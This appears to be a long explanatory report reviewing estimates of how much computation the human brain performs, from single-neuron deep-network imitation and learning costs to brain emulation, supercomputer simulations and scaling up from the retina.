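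A network with seven layers and 128 channels in each layer explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. For spikes, it scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the neuron spiked than in a randomly chosen millisecond when it did not. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

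Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are channels at synapses that open fully only if neurotransmitter has arrived and the local voltage is already raised. One input can therefore greatly strengthen the effect of another nearby. The channels also stay open for a relatively long time. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

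Carlsmith estimated the cost of the larger network, and Beniaguev told him that the figure looked about right. In each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps to produce 128 outputs:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications and additions.

Each of the other six layers does the same with the 128 outputs of the layer before:

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million.

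The total is about 9.2 million pairs of operations, or 18 million FLOP. Repeating this 1,000 times a second takes 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, and running a copy for each of 10¹¹ neurons takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table rounds this to 10²¹.

Most of the first layer's inputs are zero at any moment, so a program that skipped them would need a little less computation. If each synapse received one spike per second, skipping the zeros would cut that layer's work about a thousandfold, but the other six layers would still need 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s across the brain. The scaling also treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, although most of the brain's neurons are tiny cerebellar cells with only a few short dendrites. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone, the full network would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. So if the deep network were the right measure of a pyramidal neuron, the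 cortex could account for most of the brain's computation despite its small share of the neurons.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had already reached about 10²¹ FLOP/s in a 2015 blog post by adding up the processing he attributed to synapses and dendrites. The agreement is weak confirmation because his figure depended on assumptions about which biological steps count as operations. Beniaguev and his colleagues instead measured the size of a network that could copy one simulated cell.

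### Whether a smaller network would do

The seven-layer network does enough arithmetic to imitate the model neuron, but it may do more than is necessary. Beniaguev and his colleagues called their measure an upper bound, thought a much smaller network might exist, and released their data so that others could look for one.

The kind of network strongly affected how well it fit the neuron. Large, deep networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer fit poorly, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights repeatedly as it moves along the input, succeeded. Even that design has no built-in representation of the neuron's branching tree or of a voltage that slowly leaks away, so some of its size may be needed to approximate features that a better-suited model would include from the start.

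Other researchers have since tried to build these features in. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) proposes an efficient model that describes a neuron's behaviour without simulating its channels. *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023) gives each synapse a response that rises and fades, and adds terms for pairs of inputs that affect each other. Its network learned from 1,000 six-second simulations of three kinds of neuron, including a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The training compared voltages rather than individual spikes, so a good fit would be easier to achieve than the result Beniaguev reported.

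The seven-layer network is a simplification of a detailed neuron model, and an early version of the work reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than that model. Carlsmith very loosely guessed from this that running the detailed model for every neuron would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If the first attempt at simplifying the model reduced the computation a thousandfold, another large reduction would not be surprising.

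### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

In July 2026, members of the same group published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the journal *PNAS*. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the December 2024 preprint of that work, turned the difficulty of imitation into a score. They took models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, with three cells from each of four divisions of the cortex's layers. For each model they trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to predict the output. A neuron that the network copied badly received a high score on their Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

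FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator equals 2. An AUC of 0.999 therefore gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an FCI of 1.

The human neurons scored 0.38 on average and the rat neurons 0.22. Part of the difference came from shape, as the total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the score and explained 74 per cent of its variance. Synapses also contributed, because the human models had stronger NMDA effects that switched on more sharply with voltage. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but did not disappear. In humans, the cells of layers 2 and 3 scored higher than those of layers 4 and 5, whereas in rats layer 5 scored higher than layers 2 and 3.

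These scores measure how poorly the network predicted a neuron's spikes, not how much computation the neuron performs. Under the formula, the human score of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994 and the rat score of 0.22 to about 0.997. The network's error was roughly twice as large for human neurons, but with only three layers it was very good at ranking milliseconds by how likely they were to contain a spike in both species. A network can have a high AUC and still predict many false spikes, because a neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every one with a spike. A network that wrongly predicted spikes in 1 per cent of the silent ones would produce ten false spikes for every real one. The imitating network was the same size for every cell, so the index cannot be used to work out how much larger it would have to be to copy a human neuron as accurately as a rat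 one.

The sample is also small, with 24 models in both the preprint and *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the published paper. The preprint reports that 23 features of a neuron's shape together explain its score completely, but a linear formula with 23 features and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly. The simpler result about dendritic area is more credible. The human synapses are another uncertainty, because experiments have given mixed results on whether NMDA effects are stronger in people. The results also don't show that human neurons are special among mammals, because the comparison was with rats, as PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* makes clear.

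The study measured how hard the neurons were to predict under random input and did not test them on any computational task. Segev nevertheless concluded that a single human neuron is "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* quotes his statement and invites readers to multiply that by 86 billion.

### Training a model neuron to perform tasks

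In 2020, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a pyramidal neuron a task that seems to need a deep network, such as classifying handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. Beniaguev (2023) used the imitating network to try to teach a realistic neuron model exclusive-or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on.

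XOR is a standard test because the simple sum from McCulloch and Pitts cannot compute it. To fire for either input alone, the neuron needs input weights w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, where θ is its firing threshold. To stay silent with no input, it needs θ > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so it also fires when both inputs are on, where XOR requires silence.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from June, takes the idea much further with a method called TwinProp. A detailed neuron model is hard to train because it is difficult to calculate from its equations how a small change at one synapse would alter the output. TwinProp uses a deep network as a "digital twin" of the neuron. It applies backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, through the twin to calculate how to change the strength and position of each synapse, then puts the resulting synapses into the detailed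 model.

After this training, a model of one rat layer 5 pyramidal cell classified natural images and sounds significantly better than either a perceptron (a weighted sum followed by a threshold) or a simple spiking neuron. It also solved XOR, random logical functions, and ten-bit parity, which means telling whether an odd or even number of ten inputs is on. Harder tasks used nonlinear effects in more of the dendrites. When the researchers removed those effects or collapsed the dendritic tree, performance fell markedly.

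The June study's result is better evidence of useful computation than a high imitation score, because the modeled neuron produced correct answers and needed its dendrites to do so. In the earlier *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed layer 5 model with the perceptron's learning rule to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes, and it performed only about as well as an ordinary perceptron. A neuron may therefore be able to compute much more than it learns to compute under a simple rule. However, the June study tested a model rather than a living cell, and nobody knows whether living neurons have a learning rule as effective as backpropagation through a digital twin.

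These tasks don't necessarily take much arithmetic either. A conventional network can solve ten-bit parity with ten threshold units. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are. The calculation takes about 100 additions. Doing it every millisecond in 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times less than the deep-network estimate.

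A neuron can perform some tasks that a perceptron cannot, even if its dendrites do not spike. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013), in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, showed that it can be enough for a branch to saturate, so that two inputs there have less than twice the effect of one. Suppose a neuron has two branches with two inputs each, and each branch has the same effect whether one or both of its inputs are active. If the neuron fires only when both branches are active, it computes a function that no single weighted sum can match, using a few extra operations.

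### Whether difficulty of imitation means useful computation

A process can be hard to predict without being able to do much. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane. Predicting one may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't necessarily do everything the supercomputer can. The deep network reproduces how the model neuron's branches and channels affect its voltage, whether or not those effects help an animal see or decide.

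Some of the detail in a neuron's activity is probably lost in noise. Random events in ion channels can shift a spike by a millisecond or so, and synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that altering one spike among millions in a large simulation completely reorganised its firing within half a second. Since real brains keep working despite such disturbances, they probably do not depend on the exact time of every spike. If only firing rates matter in some part of the brain, a model of that part that is accurate to the millisecond does more computation than necessary. But barn owls locate sounds from timing differences of less than a millisecond, and Carlsmith guesses that rates are sufficient in many settings but not all.

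Small circuits offer evidence of redundancy. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. A program could probably generate the rhythm alone without modelling neurons. In locusts, the complicated biophysics of one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to carry out a few operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a computer could perform directly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the crustacean circuit, pointed out that the circuit's mechanisms also ensure smooth changes from one mode of activity to another, which most models fail to capture.

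Several experts also argued that a neuron's output is too limited to need a very complex calculation. If each of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives one spike per second, and the spike can fall in any of 1,000 milliseconds, each spike carries about 10 bits. The neuron then receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out only about 10. This does not strictly limit the computation in between. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took around 900 years of processor time, although the answer is also only about 800 bits long. Neurons show no sign of solving such problems, but ruling this out requires some reason beyond their limited output.

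The units in artificial neural networks do little more than add weighted inputs and apply a threshold-like operation, yet these networks have achieved far more than any network of realistic neurons. Engineers can usually swap one such operation for another without losing much, which suggests that the exact rule for when a neuron fires may not matter greatly. *Jaxley* (2025) describes software that trained a realistic network, with detailed neuron shapes and 100,000 parameters, on a vision task. This shows that detailed neurons can learn, but not that they learn more than simple units would with the same amount of computation. The press release on the *PNAS* paper, British Friends of the Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), suggests that the work might lead to AI built from more complex units.

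Networks with enough simple units can do impressive things, but this doesn't show that one unit can replace one neuron. If it takes 100 units to match one pyramidal cell, a network that matches the brain would need 100 times as many units as the brain has neurons.

The main reason to keep considering the higher estimates is that researchers rarely know what a given neuron is for. They can measure how often a model's spikes match those of the real cell, but the spikes that don't match may be the ones that matter. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, gave the example of a model that performs well on average but misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Carlsmith compares such models to someone who can predict the sounds and pauses of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence. Simple models have also had most of their successes in places such as the retina, where researchers can identify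 the inputs and the task. Those neurons may be the easiest to study rather than the simplest, but it is hard to tell without comparable tests deep in the cortex.

### Where the experts stand

Neuroscientists disagree about which model of a neuron is adequate. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that simple spiking models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information-processing. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, thought it unlikely that very simplified neurons would be enough. Druckmann was not convinced that even the standard detailed models are adequate, so a simulation that closely matched one of them could still misrepresent a real neuron. Participants in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains favoured a level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the full set of chemicals in a cell,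 although they were hardly a representative group.

Carlsmith has the impression that many, and perhaps most, computational neuroscientists with a view on the subject would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary. Their routine use of simpler models is weak evidence for this, because researchers also choose models that are easy to run, fit to data and understand. Many of the people he interviewed admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, are partly based on gut feeling, the tradition a scientist trained in, or the wish for their own research to matter.

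## Learning, chemical signals and the cost of full brain emulation

Counting only spikes and firing decisions leaves out learning, which changes the weights of synapses and the firing rules of neurons. It also leaves out the effects cells have on one another through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical contacts and electric fields. Carlsmith judges that including these processes would not push the total outside 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although he counts learning among the largest uncertainties.

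### What learning adds

An estimate of the computing power needed for everything the brain can do has to include learning new skills, even though repeating a familiar task, such as tying your shoes, takes little learning. Much of learning seems to depend on changes in synaptic weights, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. Some of these changes fade within a few seconds, and others last far longer. Neurons can also adjust how easily they fire, and they grow new synapses and lose old ones.

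Many of these changes are rare compared with spikes. Carlsmith cites Zuo and colleagues (2005), who found that adult mice lost and replaced 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, over two weeks. Two weeks is about 1.2 × 10⁶ seconds. If a human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses replaced 5 per cent of them at that pace, it would replace

(0.05 × 10¹⁵) / (1.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10⁷ synapses per second.

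Even if each replacement took a million FLOP, the total would be 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Other steps in learning are slow too. Many chemical reactions inside synapses take seconds, and switching on a gene within minutes is fast for a neuron.

But a slow change can depend on fast measurements. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to whether its spikes arrive just before or just after the receiving neuron fires, and a few milliseconds make a difference. A program must therefore keep a trace of recent spikes at each synapse. If the trace fades at a steady rate, this takes little computation, because the program can ignore the trace until the next spike and then calculate how far it has faded. But if several quantities inside the synapse keep affecting one another between spikes, the program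 may have to update them every millisecond. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each FLOP per update would then add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers counting computation per time step instead of per spike one of the most salient ways to reach a higher estimate for learning.

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and the candidates differ greatly in how much computation they need. Hebbian rules change a weight according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. It roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network, according to experts Carlsmith consulted, because each forward pass needs a similar backward pass. Node-perturbation rules make random changes and keep those that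 lead to a reward. They take less computation per step, but the neuroscientist Blake Richards thought they would need more data than people learn from.

Second-order methods need far more computation because they also use the curvature of the error, meaning how the slope for each weight changes when the other weights change. A full description of the curvature for n weights has n² entries, so 10¹⁴ synapses would give 10²⁸. Paul Christiano thought it very implausible that the brain does anything like this, and Carlsmith had not heard anyone propose how it could.

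Memory provides a more plausible reason to raise the compute estimate. A synapse with a single weight cannot both learn easily and keep old memories, because the changes that store new experiences overwrite old ones. Benna and Fusi (2016) addressed this by modelling each synapse with several linked variables, some changing quickly and others slowly. Carlsmith estimated, very uncertainly, that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 such variables per synapse to an AI system, the system forgot less and took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

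The brain's energy use is another, weaker clue to how much computation learning adds. On Lennie's figures, resting voltages and spikes account for about 54 per cent of the neocortex's energy use, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, including learning would less than double the total. But a process that uses hardly any energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate, so energy use is a poor guide to the computation that detailed models need.

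Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning each time a spike arrives at a synapse. Several experts were sympathetic to a figure between 1 and 100, and Rahul Sarpeshkar had budgeted at least 10. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. The allowance covers the simpler learning rules that researchers have thought of, but people learn in ways that AI systems could not match when Carlsmith wrote, and the brain may use a rule unlike any yet proposed. Carlsmith replies that not knowing the rule is no reason by itself to expect it to need more computation. That is fair for a best guess, but the upper limit for learning is still less certain than the limit for counting spikes.

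### Other ways that brain cells signal

A signal can be vital to the brain and still need little computation. For each mechanism, Carlsmith therefore considers how quickly it acts, how precisely it targets cells, how common it is, and how strong the evidence is that it affects task performance.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how groups of neurons behave. Many are neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that diffuse through the space between cells. There is strong evidence that neuromodulators matter, since they can alter how a neuron responds to its inputs and radically change the output of a whole circuit. But most neuropeptides act slowly, through receptors that set off chemical reactions instead of opening a channel directly. They are also released rarely. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated that a neuron needs several hundred spikes to release one packet, and that for the hormone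 oxytocin, each cell releases one packet every few seconds. If all 10¹¹ neurons in the brain released a packet every three seconds, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁰ releases per second, compared with about 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second.

A program could also store one concentration for each small region of tissue instead of one for each cell. Dividing a 1.2-litre brain into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide gives 1.2 × 10⁹ cubes. Updating 100 chemicals in each cube ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s. These inputs are only illustrative, and adjusting each neuron to its local mixture would take extra computation. But they show how global signals can, as Anthony Zador told Carlsmith, be very important to a model without adding much computation.

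Glia are brain cells other than neurons, and biologists long regarded them mainly as support for neurons. The best evidence that they process information concerns astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. Astrocytes can also detect activity at a single synapse, release chemicals that affect neurons, and take part in long-term plasticity. Some respond to neurons in about 120 milliseconds, although many astrocyte calcium signals take seconds.

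The brain has about one glial cell for every neuron, so if an average glial cell needed as much computation as an average neuron, including glia would at most double the estimate. In the cerebral cortex, where Carlsmith gives a ratio of about three glial cells per neuron, the same assumption would quadruple it. Energy use suggests that the true increase is smaller. Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If glia could do most of the brain's information-processing with so little energy, the brain would probably have many more of them.

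The strongest objection is that one astrocyte may influence a huge number of synapses, about two million in humans according to Oberheim and colleagues (2006). Either most astrocytes reach far fewer synapses than that or many astrocytes share each one. On Carlsmith's figures, astrocytes make up at least a fifth of glia, or about 17 billion cells, and two million separate synapses for each would come to 3.4 × 10¹⁶, more than 30 times the highest usual count for the whole brain. If astrocytes only make a small adjustment whenever a spike arrives, a few extra FLOP per arrival would be enough to model it. Simulating the calcium in every branch of every astrocyte would take much more computation, and nobody has shown that performance depends on that level of detail.

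Gap junctions are channels that join two cells and let charged particles pass between them. They carry signals in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, and don't need a spike. Trenholm and colleagues (2013) found that a network of neurons in the mouse retina uses these connections to register the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place, whatever the object's speed.

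Gap junctions could take a lot of computing power to simulate, because a program may have to update them at every time step. If there is one gap junction for every 100 chemical synapses, or 10¹² to 10¹³ in all, one-millisecond steps would require 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ updates per second, which is more than the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Barak Pearlmutter expected each update to be simple, because the current through a gap junction is roughly proportional to the voltage difference and arrives without delay. But Stephen Larson thought the connections could create complicated dynamics. Carlsmith concludes that gap junctions add little, mainly because experts treat them as minor, which is a weaker argument than the one for slow chemicals.

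Active neurons also produce electric fields that slightly change the voltage of their neighbours (ephaptic effects). In slices of hippocampus, Chiang and colleagues (2019) saw a wave of activity cross a complete cut in the tissue, and stopped it by cancelling the field. However, the voltage changes are usually under 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts from its firing threshold. In a living brain, other activity may mask such small changes. Fully simulating the fields through all the brain's tissue would take a lot of computation, but the fields come from groups of cells and act on groups of cells, so a simple summary might capture any useful effect.

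Carlsmith also considers signals that travel along axons without spikes, and a proposal that blood flow helps process information. He felt he knew little about the axon signals, in which small changes in voltage can alter how much neurotransmitter an axon releases. Changes in blood flow take hundreds of milliseconds and affect whole clusters of cells, and most experts seem to regard them as a by-product of neural activity.

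For all these mechanisms, he follows the usual practice of computational neuroscientists, who treat spikes and synaptic plasticity as the main ways the brain processes information. He acknowledges that this practice may partly reflect old assumptions and the limits of experiments. Critics of the practice have a good case that researchers don't yet know which mechanisms matter, but less evidence that any one mechanism would multiply the computation required a thousandfold.

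### Why emulation budgets are higher

Some published estimates of the computing power needed to model a human brain are far above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Many of them concern emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their terms, a simulation has to reproduce only the outward results, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes. One of their higher standards of success is a model that keeps most of the individual's memories and skills, so that people who knew an animal could recognise its emulation.

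Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time depend on what the model represents:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, or the chemicals involved in a cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

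The lowest figure matches Carlsmith's central estimate. The figure for spiking neurons is ten times the top of his range, but Sandberg and Bostrom also count updates at idle synapses, which he leaves out. The much larger figures come from adding biological detail. They apply to matching the brain's task performance only if its abilities depend on that detail and no other program could produce them with less computation.

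Emulation is attractive because it needs little understanding of how the whole brain works. If engineers know every part and the rules for how the parts affect one another, the model's behaviour should follow, even if nobody can explain why a piece of cortex is wired as it is. But engineers who don't know what a part is for can't safely leave it out or replace it with something simpler. A program that emulates an old computer can usually ignore the machine's electronics, but the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap notes that reproducing an analogue video effect may require simulating the circuits in detail.

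A model can ignore fine detail if the larger-scale behavior can be predicted without it, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. You can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom, but to predict turbulence you have to simulate the small eddies. They thought the brain might have scale separation at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision. This shows that small events can have large effects, but a spiking model would include the firing of a single neuron, so the experiment is not evidence that a model needs to simulate molecules.

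Researchers still don't know which biological details a brain emulation must include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a central unresolved question and lists gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is poorly understood. It proposes collecting complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and then finding out which details a faithful model needs. Since Carlsmith wrote, models of *C. elegans* based on its wiring have reproduced specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly have reproduced the known dynamics of some circuits.

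Zanichelli and colleagues also use an example to distinguish copying what a person produces from copying the person's brain. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A machine that writes software or reviews papers doesn't need any particular person's memories, so it doesn't need the detail that preserves them.

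### The largest simulations

The table compares the 2013 simulation on the K computer with two from 2025 to show how much computing different levels of detail require in practice.

| Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Parts of 32 areas of macaque cortex | 32 graphics processors (GPUs) | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | about 15 seconds |
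| Whole mouse cortex | Fugaku supercomputer | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 seconds |

The macaque network comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners built the mouse cortex model. The two networks have almost the same number of synapses, but the macaque network ran on 32 processors and the mouse model used all of Fugaku's roughly 159,000 computing nodes. The macaque network represents each neuron as a single point, while the mouse model divides each one into hundreds of compartments to capture the electrical activity in its dendrites.

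The mouse run also gives a rough check on the cost of such detail. Fugaku can perform 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to GeekWire, so in 32 seconds it could have performed at most

4.42 × 10¹⁷ × 32 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Divided among 10 million neurons, that is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP available for each second of one neuron's activity. Carlsmith's very loose guess for a detailed neuron model was 10¹³. If each of a human brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed as much as Fugaku had available per neuron, the brain would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. The real requirement for this model is probably lower, because programs rarely use all of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity, and human neurons differ from mouse neurons.

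Simulations with simpler neurons have come much closer to human scale. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that houses Fugaku, describes a 2022 model of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses as the first human-scale simulation. The model has about 780 synapses per neuron, fewer than the 1,000 to 10,000 that Carlsmith assumes, and its total is well below 10¹⁴. It reproduced some resting brain waves, which is far less than performing a task.

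A network with as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex may fit on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues presented this network of 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses as a projection, although Futurism wrote that researchers had demonstrated that it could run there. The largest network they ran used 1,024 GPUs and had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To estimate the memory needed for larger networks, they had a few processors build only their own shares of a huge one. No spikes passed between neurons in those tests, so the tests could not show how fast a complete network would run.

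Such a network needs so many processors because its synapses have to fit in memory. In the run on 1,024 GPUs, each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, which allows at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 40,000 GPUs, however little arithmetic each synapse needed. The GPUs also have to exchange spikes, which Golosio and colleagues call the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that, for mammalian brains in general, memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations more than raw processing power does.

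Even with better hardware, researchers would lack the measurements needed to make a model accurate. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that Fugaku could hold a detailed simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but that making it realistic would take far more data. The mouse model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original map of *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

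## Checks from retinas, vision programs, energy and communication

Estimates that start from spikes, dendrites or synaptic chemistry depend on a judgement about which biological details matter. Carlsmith also tried methods that avoid some of that judgement. He scaled up from parts of the brain whose tasks computer programs can already do, calculated how much computation the brain's energy supply could support, and looked briefly at how much information brains and computers move around. The results, from about 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, vary far too widely to settle on a figure, but they can help show whether his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is badly wrong.

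### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, turns light into nerve signals and begins to process them. About a million ganglion cells carry the results to the brain along the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most neural circuits, so it is a good place to compare biology with software.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each ganglion cell as reporting an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. To match it, a computer would need

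10⁶ cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. If one instruction is roughly equivalent to one FLOP, that is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

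The ratio of volumes is uncertain. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 160 micrometres, which comes to 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is then only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 4 × 10¹². Sarpeshkar's volume seems more plausible than the 0.015 cubic centimetres implied by Moravec's ratio. Spread over Sarpeshkar's area, Moravec's volume would make a sheet 6 micrometres thick, about the width of one small cell, although the retina has several layers of cells.

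Volume may also be the wrong basis for scaling. The table shows how the answer changes with other ratios that Carlsmith collected.

| Basis for scaling | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |

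The range for scaling by neurons depends on whether one counts the retina's 100 million light-detecting cells. Anders Sandberg preferred scaling by neurons to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain have different structures. Moravec replied that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can replace a few large neurons with many small ones that use the same total energy and material. By the figures behind the table, a retinal neuron has at most about a hundred synapses, whereas the average for the brain is 1,000 to 10,000. If the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of synapses, as most estimates assume, then scaling by synapses is the consistent choice. It gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but the result then depends on the uncertain synapse count that the method was supposed to avoid.

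The figure for the retina itself leaves out some of what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina predicts where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold in a day, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Ten images per second may also be too slow, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, but correcting the rate would only multiply the total by five. Barak Pearlmutter nevertheless expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

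It is harder to know whether the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, its neurons have fewer connections than those of the cortex, and its signals run mostly in one direction, while cortical circuits have many loops. But Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. One of them, Markus Meister, told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simplistic and probably has a hundred types of cell.

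### Networks that imitate retinal cells

Newer models built to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send need far more arithmetic than Moravec allowed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, and the retina's own reliability was 0.8. Predicting one cell's output for one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

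Most of that computation is in the first layer, which processes the image and can be shared by many cells. For 2,500 cells the total rises only to 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, a million cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The estimate depends heavily on how many cells share the first layer. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and if only ten could share the layer, each would need 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and the whole retina 2 × 10¹⁵.

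Batty and colleagues (2017) modelled primate retinal cells with a two-layer network and captured about 80 per cent of the variance that a model could explain. The network uses about 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. If every cell needed its own copy, the retina would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Applying the ratios in the table to the two networks gives estimates from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

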